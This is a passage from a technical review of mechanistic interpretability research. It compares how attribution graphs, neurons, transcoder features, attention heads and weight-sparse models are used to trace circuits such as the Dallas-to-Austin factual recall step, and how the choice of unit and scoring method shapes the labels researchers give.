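Earlier work on factual recall analyzed whole components and used single-step questions. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored activations from a clean run to see which ones recovered it. MLP blocks in the middle layers had the largest effect at the subject's last token. In 2023, Geva and colleagues gave a more detailed account, in which MLP blocks enrich the subject's representation with many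 associated attributes and attention heads in later layers extract the requested one.

This account assigns roles to both MLP blocks and heads, but more by range of layers than by named component. It also covers only one lookup. If the MLP blocks add "Texas" at the token "Dallas", some later part of the model still has to get from "Texas" to "Austin". Patching a whole block could show that the block matters for the answer, but the block's output would mix "Texas" with everything else it adds at that token.

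### The graph for Dallas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) presents an attribution graph for this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues sets out the method. Even after pruning, such graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers merged features into supernodes. The main account consists of six supernodes: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

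The "Dallas" features, with some contribution from "state", activate the "Texas" features. "Capital" activates "say a capital", a group of features that promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".

To test this, the researchers suppressed or replaced whole groups of features. In one experiment, they switched off the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a similar question about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin alone would not explain why the output became California's capital.

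However, a direct link may exist alongside the two steps. In a 2025 joint report by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a graph for Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph contains "Texas" features followed by "say Austin" features, but also paths straight from Dallas to Austin.

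### What the labels describe

The labels in these graphs fall into three broad types:

| Type | Example | What supports the label |
|---|---|---|
| Input detector | "Dallas" | the feature is active on a particular word or category of words |
| Intermediate concept | "Texas" | the feature is active on text about Texas, and here it is active although the prompt doesn't mention Texas |
| Output feature | "say Austin" | the feature is active just before "Austin" or raises its logit |

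The attention head label "name mover" describes an operation that applies to any name, whereas "Texas" describes one piece of content and doesn't specify what the model does with it. No node in the graph represents a general rule for turning a state into its capital. The closest is "say a capital", which promotes capitals without choosing among them. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". Such a graph can show the steps that lead to "Austin" on one prompt, but it can't directly show how the model stores facts.

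It can also be hard to decide whether a feature represents a concept or promotes a word. Birardi and Paulo, in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), name a feature "Texas" if it is consistently most active on that word. They name a feature "Say (Austin)" if its activation peaks on "is" immediately before "Austin". A third category covers relationships, so a feature active across phrases about location can be named "(containing) related".

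Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, also separate concepts from output features, but their instructions discard most grammatical and relational patterns. They give "containment verb" as an example of a group to dissolve. The same feature could therefore be named in one study and missing from the diagram in the other. Since both studies start from features, this difference would come entirely from the labelling rules.

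### Supernodes as a second choice of unit

Researchers who choose sparse features as the unit of analysis usually end up with a diagram of supernodes, which are groups of features. They therefore make a second choice of unit when they group the features, after the algorithm has found and pruned the graph. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that fully annotating one graph takes a researcher one to two hours.

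The right grouping depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, Patel and colleagues suggest that features for neighbouring southern states might form one group while "Texas" stays separate. For a question about the climate of the American South, merging them all might make more sense.

Merging features also affects the arrows in the diagram. Suppose three "Texas" features add 0.5, 0.4 and −0.3 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If the researcher merges all three by adding their effects, the arrow has a strength of 0.6, and the reader can't see that one of the features has a negative effect. If the researcher leaves the third feature out, the same graph produces an arrow with a strength of 0.9.

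### The same six groups among Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals and scored neurons with relevance patching, this time without a second prompt for comparison. They kept a neuron if it accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, and excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

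For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the groups in Anthropic's graph.

| Group | Neurons | Details from their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | one responds mainly to Houston, the other to various places in Texas |
| State | 6 | one is specific to English, one works across languages, and one concerns statehood |
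| Capital | 6 | one is specific to English, one works across languages, and one responds to Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | none given |
| Say a capital | 4 | all four descriptions mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | one concerns words ending in "un" |

Some labels fit the groups better than they fit the individual neurons. According to their descriptions, neither of the two "Dallas" neurons is specific to Dallas. The label makes sense on this prompt because Dallas is the only Texan city in it, but on another prompt "Houston" or "places in Texas" might fit the same two neurons.

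Arora and colleagues call the match with Anthropic's categories striking because they used a different model and a different unit of analysis. But the matching names alone are fairly weak evidence, because the researchers knew the earlier categories, chose neurons partly for their descriptions, and left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This agrees with the swap experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The "state" result suggests that a group can have a clear meaning and still have little effect on the answer, although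 the researchers report only one multiplier for each group.

The researchers also steered a single layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group across all 50 questions. Its automatically generated description refers to the word "is" in connection with state capitals. By changing only this neuron's activation, they could make the state's name replace the capital as the top prediction in a majority of the questions. One neuron can therefore have a large and consistent effect on the second step, even though the circuit contains hundreds of neurons.

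It remains unclear how much a CLT adds to what neurons can show. Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLT with a baseline that kept only the most active neurons. Arora and colleagues point out that they didn't report the more direct comparison, which uses the same tracing method with neurons in place of CLT features. Ameisen and colleagues say that neurons can yield useful insights with the rest of the method unchanged, and that they chose CLTs because the resulting circuits were easier to interpret.

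### The missing step between "Dallas" and "is"

Attention heads have to carry information about Dallas to the last token, "is". Geva and colleagues describe the heads as extracting the attribute at this step, but in the graphs of CLT features and neurons, the step is only part of an edge. Researchers using these newer graphs therefore name the content, such as "Texas", but not the heads that Geva and colleagues credited with retrieving it.

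The OpenMOSS group's Dallas graph for Qwen3-1.7B fills this gap with learned attention units. It still needs supernodes, which the researchers also formed largely by hand. Adding attention units means there are more kinds of node to sort, and a unit that carries "Texas" to the last token could reasonably join the "Texas" group or form its own.

### Grouping neurons by what they do

Researchers have begun to automate the grouping, which the 2025 joint report still listed as an open question. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by their function in the circuit. For each neuron and prompt, they calculate how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. They call these two lists the neuron's attribution profile.

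Researchers use profiles because the token on which a neuron is active may reveal little about what activated it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A neuron's effect can also appear at a later token. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

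Let $r_{in}$ be the similarity between two neurons' input lists and $r_{out}$ the similarity between their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The overall similarity on one prompt is their harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2\, r_{in}\, r_{out}}{r_{in} + r_{out}}$$

If the two values are 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.45, lower than the ordinary average of 0.6. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but have opposite effects on the output, $r_{out}$ is zero and so is the result. The method is therefore unlikely to put a neuron that promotes "Austin" in the same group as one that suppresses it. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the neurons by their similarities, averaged over prompts.

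With 64 groups, 0.0% of pairs within a group (after rounding) had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a simpler method. The groups were not sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means perfectly distinct groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. The researchers also chose the number of groups by hand, and that number determines how finely the circuit is divided.

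On the Dallas question, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off most groups had little effect on the top predictions, but some had a large one:

| Group switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top prediction, with 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

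These effects resemble those of the manual groups. "Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. But the automatic label "Dallas Texas" combines the city and the state, which were separate steps in the manual groupings. Someone who read only that label might not realise that the model first recognises Dallas and then recalls Texas.

In the ADAG study, Arora and colleagues also compared a language model's labels with a human expert's on the same eight groups of neurons, chosen manually for the Dallas question. A second language model predicted each group's profile from its label, and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. For inputs, the model's labels averaged 0.774 and the expert's 0.779. For outputs, the model's averaged 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The comparison favoured the model, because the researchers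 used the best of 20 descriptions it had written, as judged by the same score.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues group features with a simpler method that doesn't use the connections between them. GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each transcoder feature in a graph for Gemma-2-2B. It then groups the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a graph of 585.

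To evaluate the groups, the researchers compared them with human annotations of 15 graphs. Each group also received a summary description, which another language model used in two tests. In the first, the model had to pick out a member of the group from ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to identify which five of ten passages activate features in the group.

| Who or what formed the groups | Found the member feature | Found the passages |
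|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Expected from guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did clearly better at identifying features, but this test favors them because GPT-5 mini formed the groups by comparing descriptions, and the test measures whether the descriptions in a group belong together. People may have merged features with different descriptions because those features played the same role in the graph. The automatic groups and people's groups did almost equally well on the test with passages, which comes closer to what the features respond to. Neither test measures whether a grouping correctly describes the model's calculation.

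The method reliably found the intermediate step. For 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of US states and countries, it produced a group for the correct state or country. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained a relevant feature that was left ungrouped, and in the third it contained no such feature. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling the group's activation raised that probability, including on questions the model originally got wrong.

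The 97% figure might be lower for behaviours that researchers understand less well. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's top three predictions, so it could infer which state to look for. It was also instructed to keep intermediate reasoning steps, although it had to take group names from the feature descriptions. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure that other researchers had already found.

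Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave on other prompts related to the original question. To test a grouping, they suppress the features labelled with one entity and amplify those labelled with another, much like the swap of Texas for California. They compare the result with an equally strong intervention on influential features chosen without regard to their labels. The control is useful because suppressing almost any influential set of features could make "Austin" less likely. If the labelled groups work no better than the control, their labels add little.

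Automation also lets researchers search for behaviours nobody chose in advance. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had another model rate them, and read the ten most promising, two of which they considered interesting. In one, the model continues a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they present such graphs as sources of hypotheses.

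### Can a CLT skip the intermediate step?

All the groupings above depend on the intermediate step appearing in the graph. Critics of CLTs argue that the training objective can reward a CLT for leaving such steps out, because its features can write directly to later layers.

They demonstrated this with a small network that they built by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer make the comparisons:

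$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

A neuron in the second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $c$ and $d$ also differ, either $g$ or $h$ is 1, so the sum in the second layer is 2 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 − 1 = 0. The network therefore needs two steps, and the second uses the results of the first.

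When the critics trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one combination of inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph made from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, without the comparisons in between. Per-layer transcoders, which each write only to their own layer, kept both steps.

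The explanation lies in the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used. For a feature with activation $a$, it is proportional to

$$\tanh\left(c\, \|W_{dec}\|\, a\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant and $W_{dec}$ joins the feature's output vectors for all layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. Take $N = 2$ and let $c$ and $a$ both be 1. One feature that writes to both layers costs $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$, while two features that write to one layer each cost $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$. The shortcut is cheaper even though it reconstructs the same outputs. It may require more features in total, such as one for each combination of inputs, but the penalty applies only to those that are active.

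Real language models show some evidence of the same tendency. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the critics compared CLT and per-layer transcoder graphs for the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph showed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features were also active on 11 of 20 new lists and on none of 20 control texts. The CLT graph had no such features, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

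The evidence from Gemma is less conclusive than the toy example because nobody knows the model's true circuit. Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the CLT gave the better account. One response to the critics was that their example shows only that this CLT missed one feature. Another was that a single layer could solve the toy task, so it may not matter which mechanism the graph shows. The critics replied that a CLT is supposed to explain the original network, which does use two steps, as removing its second-layer neuron shows. A further suggestion was to test inputs other than 1 and −1, where a lookup table might give different answers from the original network. With more inputs, a complete lookup table may also need too many features to be practical.

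The critics proposed adding up the lengths of a feature's individual output vectors, so that the penalty for writing to $N$ layers would be about $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$. Someone who had tried a similar change on Qwen 3 models reported little difference in how active features were distributed across layers, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

For the Dallas question, the CLT did include "Texas", and changing the "Texas" features changed the answer as expected. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt the intermediate step, but more reason to doubt direct edges in CLT graphs, since an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could reflect either a real association or a skipped step. This doubt applies less to the direct paths in Gemma-2-2B, because they probably came from per-layer transcoders, the only kind the researchers' software supported at first.

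### How the joint report compares transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters and compared them on 260 prompts. CLTs generally did better at a given level of sparsity, though the per-layer versions were "not dramatically worse". But CLTs need much more memory. In a 12-layer model, per-layer transcoders need 12 sets of output vectors, while a CLT needs 12 + 11 + ... + 1 = 78.

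Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to error nodes. This is a sensible measure of how much a graph explains, but it wouldn't detect the problem in the toy network. A CLT that goes straight from the inputs to the answer leaves no error, so it would get a perfect score. CLTs' advantage on this measure therefore doesn't establish that they show the right steps.

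The report recommends training transcoders to have about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found that this explained more than relying on either training or pruning alone. Because this approach requires a weaker sparsity penalty, it might also reduce the incentive to skip steps, but they did not test this.

Researchers report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, for example by turning a circular arrangement of numbers into a list of separate lookup features. In many graphs, error nodes are so common that researchers can't trace the important circuits at all, and better grouping can't solve this.

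## Whether the names depend on task, model and method as well as unit

In the Dallas graphs of features and neurons, researchers named the places but not the heads that carry information about them. In the circuit for Mary and John, they named heads but not MLP blocks. The two cases differ in unit of analysis, but also in task, model and method of scoring components.

Heads are easier than MLP parts to test and draw, but there are at least three other reasons why head names might dominate. Many of the tasks researchers chose require copying a token from earlier in the text, and only heads can move information between positions. Patching between two nearly identical prompts finds only the parts that respond to the difference, so it can hide MLP work that the prompts share. Or heads may really be more modular than MLP blocks, with each head doing one job that a short name can describe. These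 explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | If the task changes | If the model changes | If the unit or method changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying tasks | heads matter less when the answer isn't in the prompt | little change | heads matter for copying whenever the analysis includes attention |
| Similar prompts | MLP parts appear when the two prompts need different calculations | little change | noise or ablation reveals MLP parts that similar prompts hide |
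| Modular heads | a head keeps its role | roles recur in other models | smaller units don't split a head into unrelated functions |

### What two similar prompts cancel

*How to use and interpret activation patching* compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds parts that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any part that only makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing in both prompts.

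Suppose that in both prompts an MLP block adds 4 to the logit of every country, a head adds 3 to the logit of the named leader's country, and the word "the" has a logit of 5.

| Run | "Germany" | "America" | "the" | "Germany" minus "America" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel prompt | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Biden prompt | 4 | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| Biden prompt, head's activation from Merkel prompt | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
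| Biden prompt, block's activation from Merkel prompt | 4 | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| Merkel prompt, block removed | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

Patching the head accounts for the entire difference of 6, and patching the block has no effect. But without the block, the model would answer "the". If these were the only three tokens, the probability of "Germany" would fall from 84% to 12%. The logit difference would still be 3, because the block raises both countries' logits equally. The usual combination of similar prompts and logit difference therefore hides this block in two ways.

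The cancellation affects only computation that the prompts share. When Hanna and colleagues changed the starting year in their greater-than sentences, they changed what the MLP blocks had to compare, and the blocks stood out.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared two corruption methods with the model, task and unit held fixed. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They corrupted the subject either by replacing it with a similar subject or by adding random noise to its embeddings, then restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. The peak was two to five times as high as with replacement, which produced no obvious peak there.

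The cancellation explanation predicts this, since noise can also destroy what two landmarks have in common. But for some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the more concentrated MLP effects. Noise can also push a model into states it never normally reaches. In GPT-2 small, it largely disrupted the attention pattern of duplicate token head 0.10, and the head then seemed to harm performance, although it normally helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement for this reason. The higher MLP peak may reflect hidden MLP work, damage from the noise, or both. Meng and colleagues also used noise, so the same doubt applies to their factual-recall result.

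### Changing the task, the model or the scoring

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani applied the same procedure to five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colours, and two sets of science questions. They scored every head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10% for each prompt. A task's circuit consists of the components they kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this twice, once with integrated gradients and once with relevance patching (RelP).

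The table gives the percentage of each circuit that consists of heads. The rest is MLP blocks.

| Model | Addition, integrated gradients | Names, integrated gradients | Addition, RelP | Names, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 5% | 39% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0% | 5% | 38% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51% | 65% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 53% | 65% | 44% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 71% | 66% | 74% |

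Heads make up more of the circuit for names than of the circuit for addition in every model and with both methods, which is good evidence that the task matters. The difference is larger among the top 1% of parts under RelP, where the circuits for names contain only heads in all five models, while those for addition contain only MLP blocks in four models and are 82% MLP blocks in Qwen3-4B.

The scoring method can matter even more. In Gemma 2 2B, switching from integrated gradients to RelP raises the share of heads in the circuit for names from 5% to 81%, with the same model, task and unit. In the Llama and Qwen models, the two methods give similar shares for this task but often select different parts. Across all models and tasks, on average only 23% of the parts selected by either method were selected by both. By comparison, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56% under integrated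 gradients.

Much of the apparent difference between models comes from how many heads and MLP blocks each one has. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 parts, and MLP blocks alone can fill it. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and 28 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 70 parts, and at least 42 of them must be heads. For addition, integrated gradients selected an average of 42 heads and all 28 blocks. The table's 51% is lower than 42/70 because some of these heads didn't recur on enough prompts. In both models the method selected nearly every MLP block, and heads made up the rest of the top 10%.

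These results also limit how much the similarity between prompts can explain. In the names task, the two prompts differed only in that the names were swapped, yet integrated gradients still selected almost only MLP blocks in Gemma. Swapping the names presumably changes the input to many blocks, so their contributions don't cancel.

However, selecting a block doesn't lead researchers to name it. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. They looked at where the three heads attend and left the 14 blocks for future work. One head sends most of its attention to the start of the text, and the other two attend to words relevant to whichever task the model is doing.

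### Consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani's main question was whether a circuit recurs across prompts for the same task (consistency) and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks (specificity). If $S$ is the task's circuit and $C_i$ the circuit for prompt $i$, consistency over $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they compared the drop in accuracy on a task after removing its own circuit with the average drop after removing each of the other five circuits. For example, if accuracy on addition drops 60 points without the addition circuit and an average of 25 points without each of the others, the gap is 35 points.

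| Unit | Consistency, integrated gradients | Consistency, RelP | Specificity gap, integrated gradients | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The consistency figures are medians and the gaps are averages. Circuits of heads and blocks recur on nearly every prompt, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but most of their members differ from one prompt to the next. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

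Sparse features did not avoid the trade-off. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them, features had an average consistency of 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons, while heads and blocks had at least 91% on every task. Most of the difference in consistency between features and neurons came from the addition task. The specificity gap, measured here as a percentage of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for heads and blocks. The advantage of the feature circuits was that they were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 features against 2,242 neurons). Using four times as many SAE features per layer did not make the circuits more consistent.

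Results on the names task suggest why heads are easier to label there. When the researchers removed the 256 features that recurred across prompts, the model still chose the right name every time, but removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A name mover head, however, can perform the same function for any name, so some of the appeal of head names may come from a real property of heads.

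Individual heads look more specialised than whole MLP blocks, since only three of the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B were in all six circuits, compared with half of the blocks. But that doesn't make heads specific to one task. When the researchers removed only the parts that distinguished one task's circuit from another's, accuracy on other tasks usually fell at least as much as on the intended one. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%. The consistency and specificity figures combine heads with blocks, so they don't measure how modular heads are on their own.

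### Moving a head's role to another prompt

If a head has a definite role, its activation might carry that role into a new prompt. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all trained to follow instructions. The prompts involved arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates or clock times. He applied four criteria:

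1. Necessity: removing the head damages the task more than it damages other tasks.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
3. Reversal: after removal, restoring the head's original activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Transfer: moving the activation to a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the original one.

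The first three criteria are common evidence for a head's role. Quirke reports nine heads or groups of heads that met the first two. He didn't apply the transfer test to one of them because it worked mainly while the model was producing its answer. The other eight met the third criterion but failed the fourth.

| Model and task | Head or group | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change in log probability of the transferred answer |
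|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 82% | +1.209, but +1.338 in a control |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | top five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 95% | controls changed by a similar amount |
| Mistral, comparison | top five heads | 83% | controls changed by a similar amount |

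For clock times, head 0.0 seems to carry general information about the prompt rather than "addition" specifically. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the addition answer about 3.4 times as probable, but moving it from another subtraction prompt made that answer 3.8 times as probable. Without the second test as a control, the first result would look like a transfer of "addition".

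The failures leave open the possibility that some head carries an operation. To check that his method could detect a transferable state, Quirke injected a function vector, a known representation of a task, into Qwen. Success on a comparison task rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, and the heads were tested under this harder condition. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar injection worked in the one training run out of three that had formed a compact representation of the operation. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

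Quirke selected heads by how much removing them hurt performance and did not test induction heads or name movers. Some named heads have passed a related test. When Wang and colleagues copied the S-inhibition heads' output from sentences with the position signal inverted, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. That moved one piece of information within a task, whereas Quirke tried to change the task itself. His results therefore give more reason to doubt a label such as "addition head" that is based on the first three criteria than to doubt "name mover".

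Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, also give direct evidence from a toy model that one head can respond to many separate pairs of features. They trained a model with one head and 100 features in 50 dimensions, and required the head to respond to 20 pairs. The head learned to give each pair its own singular direction, and the 40 features in these pairs became nearly perpendicular to the rest. This partly answers the worry that singular vectors are perpendicular while a model's features may not be, at least for the features a head uses.

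The researchers gave the toy head its 20 jobs, so it shows only that a single head can respond to many unrelated pairs. Franco and colleagues confirmed a related prediction in GPT-2 and Pythia, where a few singular directions account for most of an attention score. This finding, together with Ahmad and colleagues' evidence that one real head can perform several independent computations, makes it unlikely that heads are generally indivisible modules.

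### Models whose heads share keys and values

The number of heads in a circuit may also depend on the model's attention design. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key and value matrices, while in grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, 28 heads share four sets.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. He removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many removals it took to cause 80% of the possible damage.

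| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Induction on random tokens | more than 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The smallest Pythia model couldn't do the induction task, so its count there means little. In the other comparisons, Qwen's circuits depend on fewer heads, and model size doesn't explain the gap. If the pattern holds more widely, researchers who study grouped-query models will have fewer heads to name.

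Grouped queries are a plausible cause, but the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect would require matched models. The fact prompts also differed in format, with sentences to complete for Pythia and questions for Qwen. The choice of facts also changed the count, which fell from 93 heads to 4 when he tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew instead of only those the whole family knew.

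The unit may not be the same in both families either. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to heads sharing keys and values, so that disabling one shared set disrupts every head that uses it. If so, what is counted as one head in Qwen2.5-7B could be up to seven, and the counts would exaggerate the difference between the families.

Concentration also doesn't imply a clear role. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in layer 0. A head that early may do general processing that nearly everything later relies on, as the first MLP block seems to do in GPT-2 small. Venkatesh removed only heads, so the results can't show how much MLP blocks contributed in either model family.

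### Models trained to have few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could therefore read from and write to very few places.

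Their units are also smaller than heads. A node is a neuron, a single channel of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single read from or write to a residual stream channel. An edge is a single nonzero weight. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a fixed limit when every other node was held at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

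One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A neuron in the first MLP block, the "quote detector", activates positively on both single and double opening marks. Another, the "quote type classifier", activates positively on double marks and negatively on single ones. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key to find the opening mark and the classifier as its value to copy the type of mark to the end.

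A head does the copying in this task, but Gao and colleagues, who use smaller units, give descriptive names to two MLP neurons and refer to the head only by its number. The task explanation correctly predicts that a head is essential, but not that the descriptive names would go to neurons.

In another task, the model had to close a list with either one bracket or two. Here the named parts are channels of the attention layers and the residual stream. An "open bracket detector" is active at each opening bracket, and a head averages its value over the text to estimate the "nesting depth". A second head turns this estimate into a yes-or-no decision, and a "nested list close" channel promotes the double bracket.

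The average falls as a list gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. If the detector's value is 1 at each of two opening brackets and 0 elsewhere, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.05 over 40. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Gao and colleagues found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This doesn't prove that the ordinary models use the same circuit. But a description that correctly predicts new errors has stronger support than a label based on examples alone.

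The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They also consider sparse models too inefficient ever to match the most capable ones. The sparsity constraint may produce neat parts that ordinary training would not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studied an even smaller unit, the single weight, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an interpretation, which was not true of ordinary models. How interpretable a unit is therefore depends on the model's training as well as on the unit.

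### Whether there is a right unit

Disagreements about units would matter less if one set of units were clearly correct. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. Researchers first hoped that heads and neurons would qualify, and later that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

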